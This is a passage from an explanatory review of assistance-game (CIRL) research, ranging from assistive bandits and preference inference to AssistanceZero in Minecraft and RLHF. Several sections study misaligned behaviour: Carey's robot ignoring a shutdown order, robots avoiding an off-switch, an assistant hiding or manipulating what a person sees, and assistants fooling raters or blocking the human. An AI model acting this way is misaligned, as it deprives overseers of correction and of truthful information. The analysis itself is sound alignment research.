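But the robot remembers what it made yesterday. If she asks for the same drink today, she liked it, and if she asks for another, she didn't. Her requests therefore reveal every reward she has received, and the robot can feed these into the best bandit algorithm available. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly. In the simulations, assistance cut this learner's regret from a little over 7 to 3.5, and the Gittins learner had 3.2 without help. With help, the Gittins learner ended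 up at about 3.9, so the worse learner made the better partner. (A perfectly trained robot would have closed that gap, since it could always have done exactly what the Gittins learner asked.)

Someone who weighs up all her past mornings before she asks for a drink gives away less about the last one. There is a limit to how well any robot can do with such requests. If it is to choose wrongly with probability at most $f$, they must carry at least

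$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which of the $N$ options is best. With four drinks and a robot that is right 90% of the time, that is 0.8 bits. Across variants of the learning rules, the more information the human's first five choices carried about the best option, the lower the regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

Win-stay, lose-shift works this well because a bad request does no harm when the robot can override it. Chan and colleagues also tried versions in which the human's own choices are carried out. The rule lost much of its advantage there, though people with more predictable rules were still easier to help. In one version, the robot either makes a person a drink or lets her make her own. The trained robot first served her a variety of drinks, then let her make her own to see what she chose, and then served that. A robot trained for a noisy expert skipped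 the first stage.

No real people took part, and each robot's training assumed that the person followed a particular learning rule. Assuming the wrong rule could be as bad as assuming none. For example, someone who mostly chose the option with the best average lost 2.20 when her robot was trained for the upper-credible-limit rule. Chan and colleagues dropped the assumption that Alice knows her reward, but they relied even more on the next assumption, that the robot knows how she gets from reward to behaviour.

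### What behaviour can't separate

In all the models so far, the designer tells the robot how Alice chooses, for example as a noisy expert, a teacher or a certain kind of learner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the robot cannot infer both this and her reward from her behaviour alone.

They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If Alice's policy is $\pi$, then any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ explains her. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so a lack of data isn't the problem. Three pairs that explain her coffee-making equally well are these:

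| Planner | Reward | Alice, according to this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | High for making coffee | Wants coffee and gets it |
| Takes the worst action | Low for making coffee | Hates coffee and always acts against her wishes |
| Makes coffee whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and has a habit |

The third planner ignores its input, so it can be paired with any reward, and her behaviour therefore rules out no reward. Whatever policy the robot adopts, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some candidate reward.

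This problem is more serious than the ambiguity described at the start, which a robot could mostly remove by hiding the beans or breaking the machine. Someone who loves coffee and acts on her wishes will behave the same in any possible kitchen as someone who hates it and acts against hers.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so "hates coffee" is about as simple as "loves coffee". Some useless explanations are simpler still. For example, a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward can be combined with a reward of 1 for whichever action Alice's policy picks. Describing this pair takes little more than describing her policy. No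 explanation can be much shorter than the description of her policy, because the policy can be computed from any explanation of it. A sensible account of Alice, with her real tastes and the particular mistakes she makes, should be longer.

They acknowledge that the argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first result. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. They argue that this won't happen in a "reasonable" language, but how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

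So the robot needs what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish. In an example Hadfield-Menell gave Filan, some pattern of firing neurons reliably predicts what a person does next. The pattern might be her anticipation of ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that she dislikes and can't stop. A robot could learn from observation alone that the pattern causes the action, but not whether the pattern represents something she wants.

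However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must share some normative assumptions, which a designer can try to build in. De Peuter and Kaski (2023) do this in a limited way in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. They note that earlier models of assistance, including CIRL, treat everything behind a person's behaviour except her reward as known in advance. Their assistant starts with a family of possible biases and infers the person's bias and reward together.

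In one of their tests, a simulated tourist planned a day out from 100 sights. About half the tourists refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. From about the eleventh interaction, an assistant that inferred whether its tourist had this bias did significantly better than assistants that assumed everyone or no one had it. In another test, the simulated person ran a small stockroom and was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. On her own she earned an average of 123.7. An assistant that took over and handed back control when it was unsure, which De Peuter and Kaski regard as representative of approaches like CIRL, raised this to 163.1. An assistant that only gave advice, which she could ignore when it was bad, raised it to 185.5, close to the 187.6 earned by a machine that knew the true reward and did everything itself.

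These results are consistent with the impossibility proof. The assistant could identify the bias because its designers had chosen a short list of possible biases, which did not include acting against all one's wishes. The simulated people also followed the model that the assistant used. De Peuter and Kaski say they didn't test what happens when that model is wrong, and that a perfect model of a real person is unlikely.

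### A truth outside the prior

A reward that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the robot observes. As Filan put it to Hadfield-Menell, a learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that rules out the truth.

Suppose Alice wants coffee before noon and tea after it, and the robot's candidate rewards don't mention the time of day. It sees her make each drink half the time and concludes that she likes them equally, and more data makes it more certain. So it serves either drink at any hour and sees no value in asking which she wants.

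Hadfield-Menell thinks that many failures, in theory and in deployed systems, come from missing features like this one. His example was Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. He and his colleagues had proposed a partial remedy, inverse reward design, in which the robot treats even a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. If the designer wrote the function for a park with only grass and paths, the robot can't learn anything from the value it assigns to lava, because the designer would have seen the same behavior whatever that value was. The robot should stay uncertain about lava and, if it is cautious, go round it. This helps with things the designer never thought to value, as long as the robot's features distinguish lava from grass.

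A gap in the prior also weakens a well-known argument for assistance games, that a robot unsure of $\theta$ has a reason to let Alice correct it or switch it off. Her reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad by her reward, so it gains by letting her. The robot has this reason only while it can still learn something about $\theta$ from her order, and only if its prior allows for the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a risky action is really worth $2 - 52\theta$, a safe one is worth 1, and $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates $2 + 52\theta$. By that formula the risky action is better for either value of $\theta$, so nothing Alice says can change the robot's choice, including an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where $\theta$ is 1 and the robot is faulty, she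 loses 50, which outweighs everything she could gain in the others. If the robot is built to obey the shutdown order regardless, she can average 0.9, unless it avoids the point where she could give the order. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and not on the whole prior being right. In Hadfield-Menell's own simulations with Smitha Milli, a robot with enough missing features could also disobey in the first round. *Human Control* (2023) adds that even a CIRL robot without such errors may ignore instructions from someone it takes to be less than rational.

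### What only one of them can see

Both players in the 2016 game see the whole state of the world, so Alice couldn't teach the robot where she keeps the spare beans. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give each player separate observations. Facts about the kitchen can then be worth communicating too, in either direction, but the problem becomes as hard as the general decentralised one. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a robot that fully shares Alice's reward would ever keep information from her, and they find three reasons it might.

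An assistant may hide information from a person because it has no other way to tell her something. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person has to pick one of the available versions of a program. The assistant can see which versions will work with her other software, but she can't. It can't send her a message, so the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows that it removes exactly those versions, the short list tells her more than the full one would. Hiding them is therefore consistent with the standard theorem that extra information never hurts a single decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, withholds nothing in this sense. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to hide individual items if it can send unlimited free messages, though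 they add that real messages take time and people misunderstand them.

The assistant may also interfere with what she sees to find out what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors and cares only slightly about the brand. Later the assistant will have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics, a choice that matters a great deal to her. If she picks whatever looks best today, her choice won't help the assistant make the later one, so its best response is to make one of today's machines look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. It doesn't need to do this if the two can talk freely, or if she is willing to signal her preference through her choice of brand. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form correct beliefs on average.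 The milder word seems right only if she does know the policy.

The third reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She can learn which is better and by how much from a long manual, or only which is better from a short summary. A perfect chooser does equally well with both. A noisy expert with $\alpha = 1$ averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that only 1 is at stake. The assistant therefore gives her the summary. This effect follows from the formula for noisy choice, so it will occur in practice only where people choose as the formula predicts.

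Private information also changes the argument about the off-switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being switched off when both play optimally, because the robot may know something she doesn't. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the robot defer to her less.

### Three people and one pot

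A robot that serves several people has to decide how to weigh their rewards. It also can no longer assume that everyone who demonstrates something wants it to learn their true reward. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a version of the apprenticeship game in which several people first show their preferences through their choices, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games, so people may have reason to mislead the robot.

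Suppose Alice shares the kitchen with Bob and Carol. On the first morning each of them makes a drink. On each later morning the robot makes one pot for all three. It makes the drink that most of them made, or picks one of their drinks at random if there is a tie. Coffee is worth 10 to Alice, tea 8 and cocoa nothing. She expects Bob to make tea and Carol to make cocoa. If she makes coffee, the three drinks tie and each later pot is worth 6 to her on average. If she makes tea, every later pot is tea, which is worth 8 to her. Making tea loses her 2 on the first morning but gains her an average of 2 on each later one, so she should make tea whenever the robot will make more than one pot.

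She did the same thing earlier, when she made tea to prepare the robot for a day without coffee. That lesson was helpful because the robot served only her, but this time she benefits by leaving Carol worse off.

If the robot makes only one pot, she gains nothing by misleading it, and if it makes only half a pot, misleading it leaves her worse off. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove a general result in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*. They call a game "collegial" when people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, and show that in such games the work reveals people's preferences straightforwardly. This gets around Gibbard's theorem, which says roughly that any procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person decide or sometimes lets people gain by acting strategically. The condition is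 least likely to hold for a very capable robot, whose later work would be worth far more than anything people did while it was watching.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Each extension makes the model more realistic but gives the designer more to specify, including how Alice learns, which biases she might have, what she can see and how her interests compare with Carol's. A sceptic can say that assistance games have only moved the difficulty, because the designer now has to describe how people act on what they want instead of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that this description can never be learned from data alone.

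*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that Alice may have no utility function to find. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some human values can't be ranked on a common scale. If this is true of the value Alice places on her work and her friendships, then $\theta$ has no true value. The robot doesn't allow for this possibility, because it assumes she has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. The paper nevertheless calls the robot's willingness to accept correction "a genuine structural improvement" over standard IRL.

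Hadfield-Menell makes a weaker claim for assistance games than the one these critics attack. He told Filan that they are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, which lets researchers state their assumptions about a situation and study what follows. He doesn't think building today's systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce the existential risk from AI, because current inference methods can't track the uncertainty that would matter. The games separate information about how the world works from information about what is good, and treat the second as something people can supply only in limited amounts.

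This is a good answer to the complaint that the difficulty has moved, since a designer can study a difficulty that appears in the model. To ask when a helpful robot would hide things, Emmons and colleagues needed a model that distinguishes what Alice sees from what the robot sees. This is a weaker answer to *The Specification Trap*, because every extension described here still gives each person a reward function, so none of them could show that a person doesn't have one.

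## Whether assistance games can be solved at useful scale

Hadfield-Menell can use assistance games as an analytical tool without anyone solving a large one. Building an assistant this way, however, requires solving a game large enough to include the things a person might really ask for. The 2016 theorem turned the game into a POMDP, but the imaginary coordinator still had to choose from far too many possible rules for Alice.

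### Letting Alice work out her own move

Malik and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2018. They noticed that the coordinator doesn't need to search through Alice's rules, because Alice knows the whole state, including $\theta$, and can pick her best action once the robot's plan is fixed.

POMDP algorithms work backwards from the end to build conditional plans, such as "boil the water, then make tea if the cupboard opened and coffee if it didn't". Under this plan, opening the cupboard on a tea morning earns 9 and going straight to wash earns 0. On a coffee morning, opening it earns −1 and going straight to wash earns 10. The planner gets the rule "open it only for tea" from these two comparisons, without having to list the other three rules.

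In symbols, let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the robot takes action $a^R$ now and then follows the plan $v(a^H)$ after seeing Alice do $a^H$. If the reward depends only on the state $s$, which here includes $\theta$, the value of the plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The maximum over $a^H$ replaces the fixed probabilities that an ordinary POMDP would use for Alice's actions. In the cooking game with four actions and ten recipes, the planner compares four values for each recipe, or 40 in all, whereas the coordinator had to choose among 1,048,576 rules. Using an average over noisy choices instead of the maximum lets the same method handle a person who makes mistakes.

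The new method was much faster. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in under half a second. Extra ingredients made the problem harder for both methods. With three, the old method hadn't finished after two hours and the new one took five seconds. This is expected, because a plan needs a response to everything Alice might do, so the number of possible plans grows rapidly as she gets more options.

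Alice sometimes signalled by waiting, as in Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, and she and the robot always made the right recipe. A robot using IRL, paired with a human who ignored it, got the recipe wrong up to half the time. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people. They found it encouraging but call it "very preliminary", and they say their method is still far from coping with the real world.

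### More houses than anyone could list

The largest step since then is *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. A human player and an assistant build a house, but only the human can see the blueprint. Both can place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, where each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each useful action and −1 for each mistaken one.

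Here $\theta$ is the blueprint, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The houses came from a collection people built in Minecraft, and the researchers held some out for testing.

Malik and colleagues' method would not work here, because it needs a value for every $\theta$, and no computer could store $10^{400}$ of them. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network by trial and error, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. If a block belongs in an empty cell with probability $p$, placing it earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant tries is wrong, so doing nothing looks like the best policy.

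PPO did a little better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra encouragement to place correct ones. They warn that an assistant trained this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out what the human wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules of the game. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks will count as correct, so the network has to predict both. It has four outputs, or "heads":

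- The policy head suggests which actions are worth considering.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward head gives, for each cell, the probability of each type of block in the blueprint.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each thing the human might do next.

The reward head needs only 11,000 numbers (1,100 cells times ten types), while a full belief would need more than $10^{400}$. It can't represent correlations between cells, such as that if one wall is brick, the others probably are too. But the expected reward from placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that cell, and the network makes new predictions whenever someone moves.

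Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, works out the resulting position, and adds the expected reward over the predicted blueprints. It continues until it reaches a new position, then adds the value head's estimate for that position and uses the total to update its scores for the actions that led there. After many repetitions, it favours the action it has explored most. Training uses the true blueprint and the human's actual moves to correct both sets of predictions directly, and teaches the policy head to reproduce the search's choices.

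The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human:

| | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| With AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

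With the assistant's help, the simulated human finished more of the house with about a fifth fewer actions. Removing the part of the network that remembers earlier moves made the assistant no help at all. That makes sense, because it has to learn $\theta$ from what it has seen the human do.

### Which human to simulate

An assistant trained with a simulated human is only useful if real people behave like the simulated one. The researchers recorded five people building 18 houses in total, nine alone and nine with an experienced player helping, and compared eight simulated humans with the recordings.

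Two of the eight models pursued reward, and one of these was roughly the noisy expert from the earlier sections. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted people's moves badly. Assistants trained with them did worst. Three other models imitated the recordings. They predicted the next move best, but their small errors accumulated, and the best predictor among them had built only 41% of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

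The last three combined imitation with search, so they built like humans while still working towards the blueprint. The one the researchers chose had built 75% after ten minutes. It was slightly worse than the pure imitators at predicting moves, but this type of simulated human generally produced the best assistants. This seems similar to Milli and Dragan's earlier warning that the model that predicts people best may not be the best for working out what they want.

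### Sixteen people and their houses

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, much as companies train language models. They first trained a network on 10,000 simulated episodes to predict a builder's moves without access to the blueprint, then fine-tuned it to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. The chosen simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the imitation assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

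Sixteen people also tried the assistants. Each practised on a house and then built the same house four more times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had placed several blocks wrongly and the person broke one or two, it would break the others.

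This is much better evidence than a simulation, because real people got help from an assistant that had never seen their house. The comparison with imitation is weaker, because the imitation assistant had only nine recorded sessions of one expert to copy, and a company training a commercial assistant has far more data. The researchers didn't test a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an assistant's behaviour and training favours what they preferred. They argue that it would be hard to apply, since more than half of the assistant's actions are movements and nobody can say whether a single step to the left was helpful.

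### A builder who isn't teaching

AssistanceZero trains the assistant with a simulated human whose policy stays fixed. This makes the human part of the environment, so AssistanceZero solves an assistance POMDP rather than the full 2016 game. Its success therefore supports serving a well-modelled person more directly than it supports having person and machine adapt to each other.

*AssistanceZero* cites the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and $\theta$, but the policy in that paper's Corollary 1 also depends on the robot's belief. The difference may not matter much in Minecraft, because the builder can often see what the assistant has understood from what it has built. The simulated humans that learned from recordings also had some memory of earlier moves, so they could react to an assistant as the recorded people had, but they couldn't discover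 new ways of teaching it.

The corrections don't settle the matter either. When a person breaks a misplaced block, the assistant learns something about the blueprint, but a person who ignored the assistant would also break the block to get her house right.

One could train the simulated human and the assistant together and see whether teaching emerges, but they might settle on a private code that no real builder would know, like the left and right turns in Hadfield-Menell's maze. Keeping the simulated human close to recorded behaviour is a sensible precaution if the assistant has to work with people it hasn't trained with.

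### Agreeing on a code, with a guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, ICML 2026) answers whether Alice and the robot can arrive at a good pair of policies when neither starts with a fixed one, though for a simpler kind of game. In each of $T$ rounds, Alice sees her current $\theta$ and acts, the robot sees her action and responds, and both get the same reward between 0 and 1. Her $\theta$ may change from round to round, but not in response to their earlier actions. Unlike the robot of 2016, this one sees the reward after each round.

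The researchers measure success by what they call assistance regret:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The first sum is the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is the reward the players did earn. The factor $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the first sum that the players have to match. The paper gives efficient algorithms for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

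An example shows where this number comes from. Suppose Alice has four gestures, and the robot can answer each with one of many possible breakfast trays. Each tray suits her on some mornings, and the two want four trays that together cover as many mornings as possible. One method is to keep adding the tray that suits her on the most mornings not yet covered. Each addition closes at least a quarter of the remaining gap to the best four trays, so after four additions at most $(3/4)^4$, or 32%, of the original gap is left. With more gestures, this bound rises towards $1/e$, or 37%.

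The method works because an extra tray is worth less the more trays there already are, a property called submodularity. The researchers show that choosing the robot's policy always has this property, and they use a more elaborate algorithm to exploit it. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomised solution, which few computer scientists believe. This limit holds even if a single planner controls both players.

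With no prior agreement, the players' regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. If they agree in advance on a codebook that translates sequences of Alice's actions into policies for the robot, the regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring the other factors in the bounds, reaching an average shortfall of 0.01 takes a hundred million rounds without the codebook and ten thousand with it.

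An algorithm can be efficient in the theoretical sense and still be far from practical. The slower bound also includes the number of human actions to the power 5/4 and the number of assistant actions to the power 3/4. With 20,000 actions each, as in the Minecraft task, it would guarantee nothing until about $10^{34}$ rounds had passed, though the researchers say that this dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

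A guarantee of 63% is also modest. If Alice's gesture in the kitchen were free, the best pair of policies would earn 10 every morning and the guarantee would come to about 6.3. A robot that ignored her and always made coffee would average 6. (The algorithms might do much better than their guarantee in so easy a game.)

The proof makes progress on equilibrium acquisition, the problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open in 2016, because the two players find a workable code by playing. But the division of work is awkward, because a designer can program only the robot and Alice has the harder job. The robot needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it has seen, and it keeps a separate record of what has worked after each of Alice's gestures. Alice has to run the planning algorithm for both players, follow her half of the plan, and change it rarely enough for the robot to catch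 up.

The 2016 game describes a long interaction under a single, unchanging preference, and the researchers leave that case for later.

### Why most assistants are built another way

Proponents concede that few people have taken up the approach. *AssistanceZero* describes assistance games as a poorly studied way to train AI assistants, one that researchers have "largely dismissed in complex settings". In the LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one participant likes CIRL but calls it a first step, because nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what a machine can observe, and because the inference becomes impractical as the environment gets larger and runs for longer.

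The robot's belief can also become more complicated when the person is still learning about her own reward. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan describes the assistive bandit as probably the simplest assistance game of this kind. Even there, the robot has to track what Alice might have concluded from each drink she has tried, as well as which drink is best.

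AssistanceZero partly addresses the complaint about inference, since its network learned a usable approximation to a belief that nobody could have written down, but it doesn't address the complaint about modelling people. A blueprint also specifies exactly which blocks are right, and few of the things people want are so precisely defined.

Another objection would remain even with faster algorithms, because it comes from how deep learning works. In the 2016 game, the designer decides how the robot reasons about $\theta$. In deep learning, training searches for a network that scores well, and the designer doesn't choose how that network reasons. One network might score well because it keeps an uncertain estimate of what people want and updates it by observing them. Another might have learned habits that produce the same behavior on every training example. The arguments about asking questions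 and accepting correction apply only to the first network, and designers don't know how to ensure that training produces it.

With its search switched on, the Minecraft assistant explicitly averages over possible blueprints before it moves. With the search off, it did just as well, although the policy head then chose each move directly and nobody had specified how. Still, training in an assistance game does favour networks that use evidence about the human, because no fixed habit can fit $10^{400}$ blueprints, and the assistant without a memory failed. I expect this pressure to produce something like a belief about the houses the network trained on. That belief might not survive in unfamiliar situations, where the safety argument depends on it.

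### Ratings, and assistants that talk

By 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback had become the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare or rate the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards responses that the second one scores highly. The coffee objection hardly arises here, because people judge the assistant's own output and nobody has to translate a reward from Alice's position into the robot's. But the raters judge from outside the game, and the method doesn't model why they gave a rating or what they might be trying to teach. According to *AssistanceZero*, an assistant can therefore gain by fooling the raters, and it has little reason to ask a question that would help later, because they usually judge one response at a time.

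The paper ends by sketching how an assistance game could replace this method. The chat messages would be the actions, and $\theta$ would be a written task description hidden from the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. The assistant could then earn a higher reward by asking a clarifying question, but not by fooling the simulated user. For a programming assistant, $\theta$ could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass. Some of the tests would be hidden from the user, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs that she hadn't noticed.

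Hidden tests seem more solid than a judge, because a judge's verdict would be the assistant's payoff, and an assistant that learned to fool the judge would have the old incentive back. The sketch also depends on the simulated user being realistic, much as the Minecraft assistant depended on its simulated builder. Researchers have begun to study simulated users themselves, for example in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

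Other recent work still aims to help the user but doesn't have the assistant infer a reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use only existing text to train an assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants. They want the assistant to step aside when an important decision comes up. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. This approach avoids tracking a belief over everything a person might want, but an assistant that never forms a view of her goal can't complete the task for her.

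*GTAlign* (2025) keeps the two players but gives them separate payoffs. In its example, a user can ask a vague question or a detailed one. If she asks a vague question, the model does best to answer directly, and if the model always answers directly, she does best to be vague. Each then gets 1. A reply that draws a more detailed question out of her can get each of them 3. Players can also get stuck in a worse outcome when they share every reward, as Alice and the robot did when she never opened the cupboard and it always made coffee.
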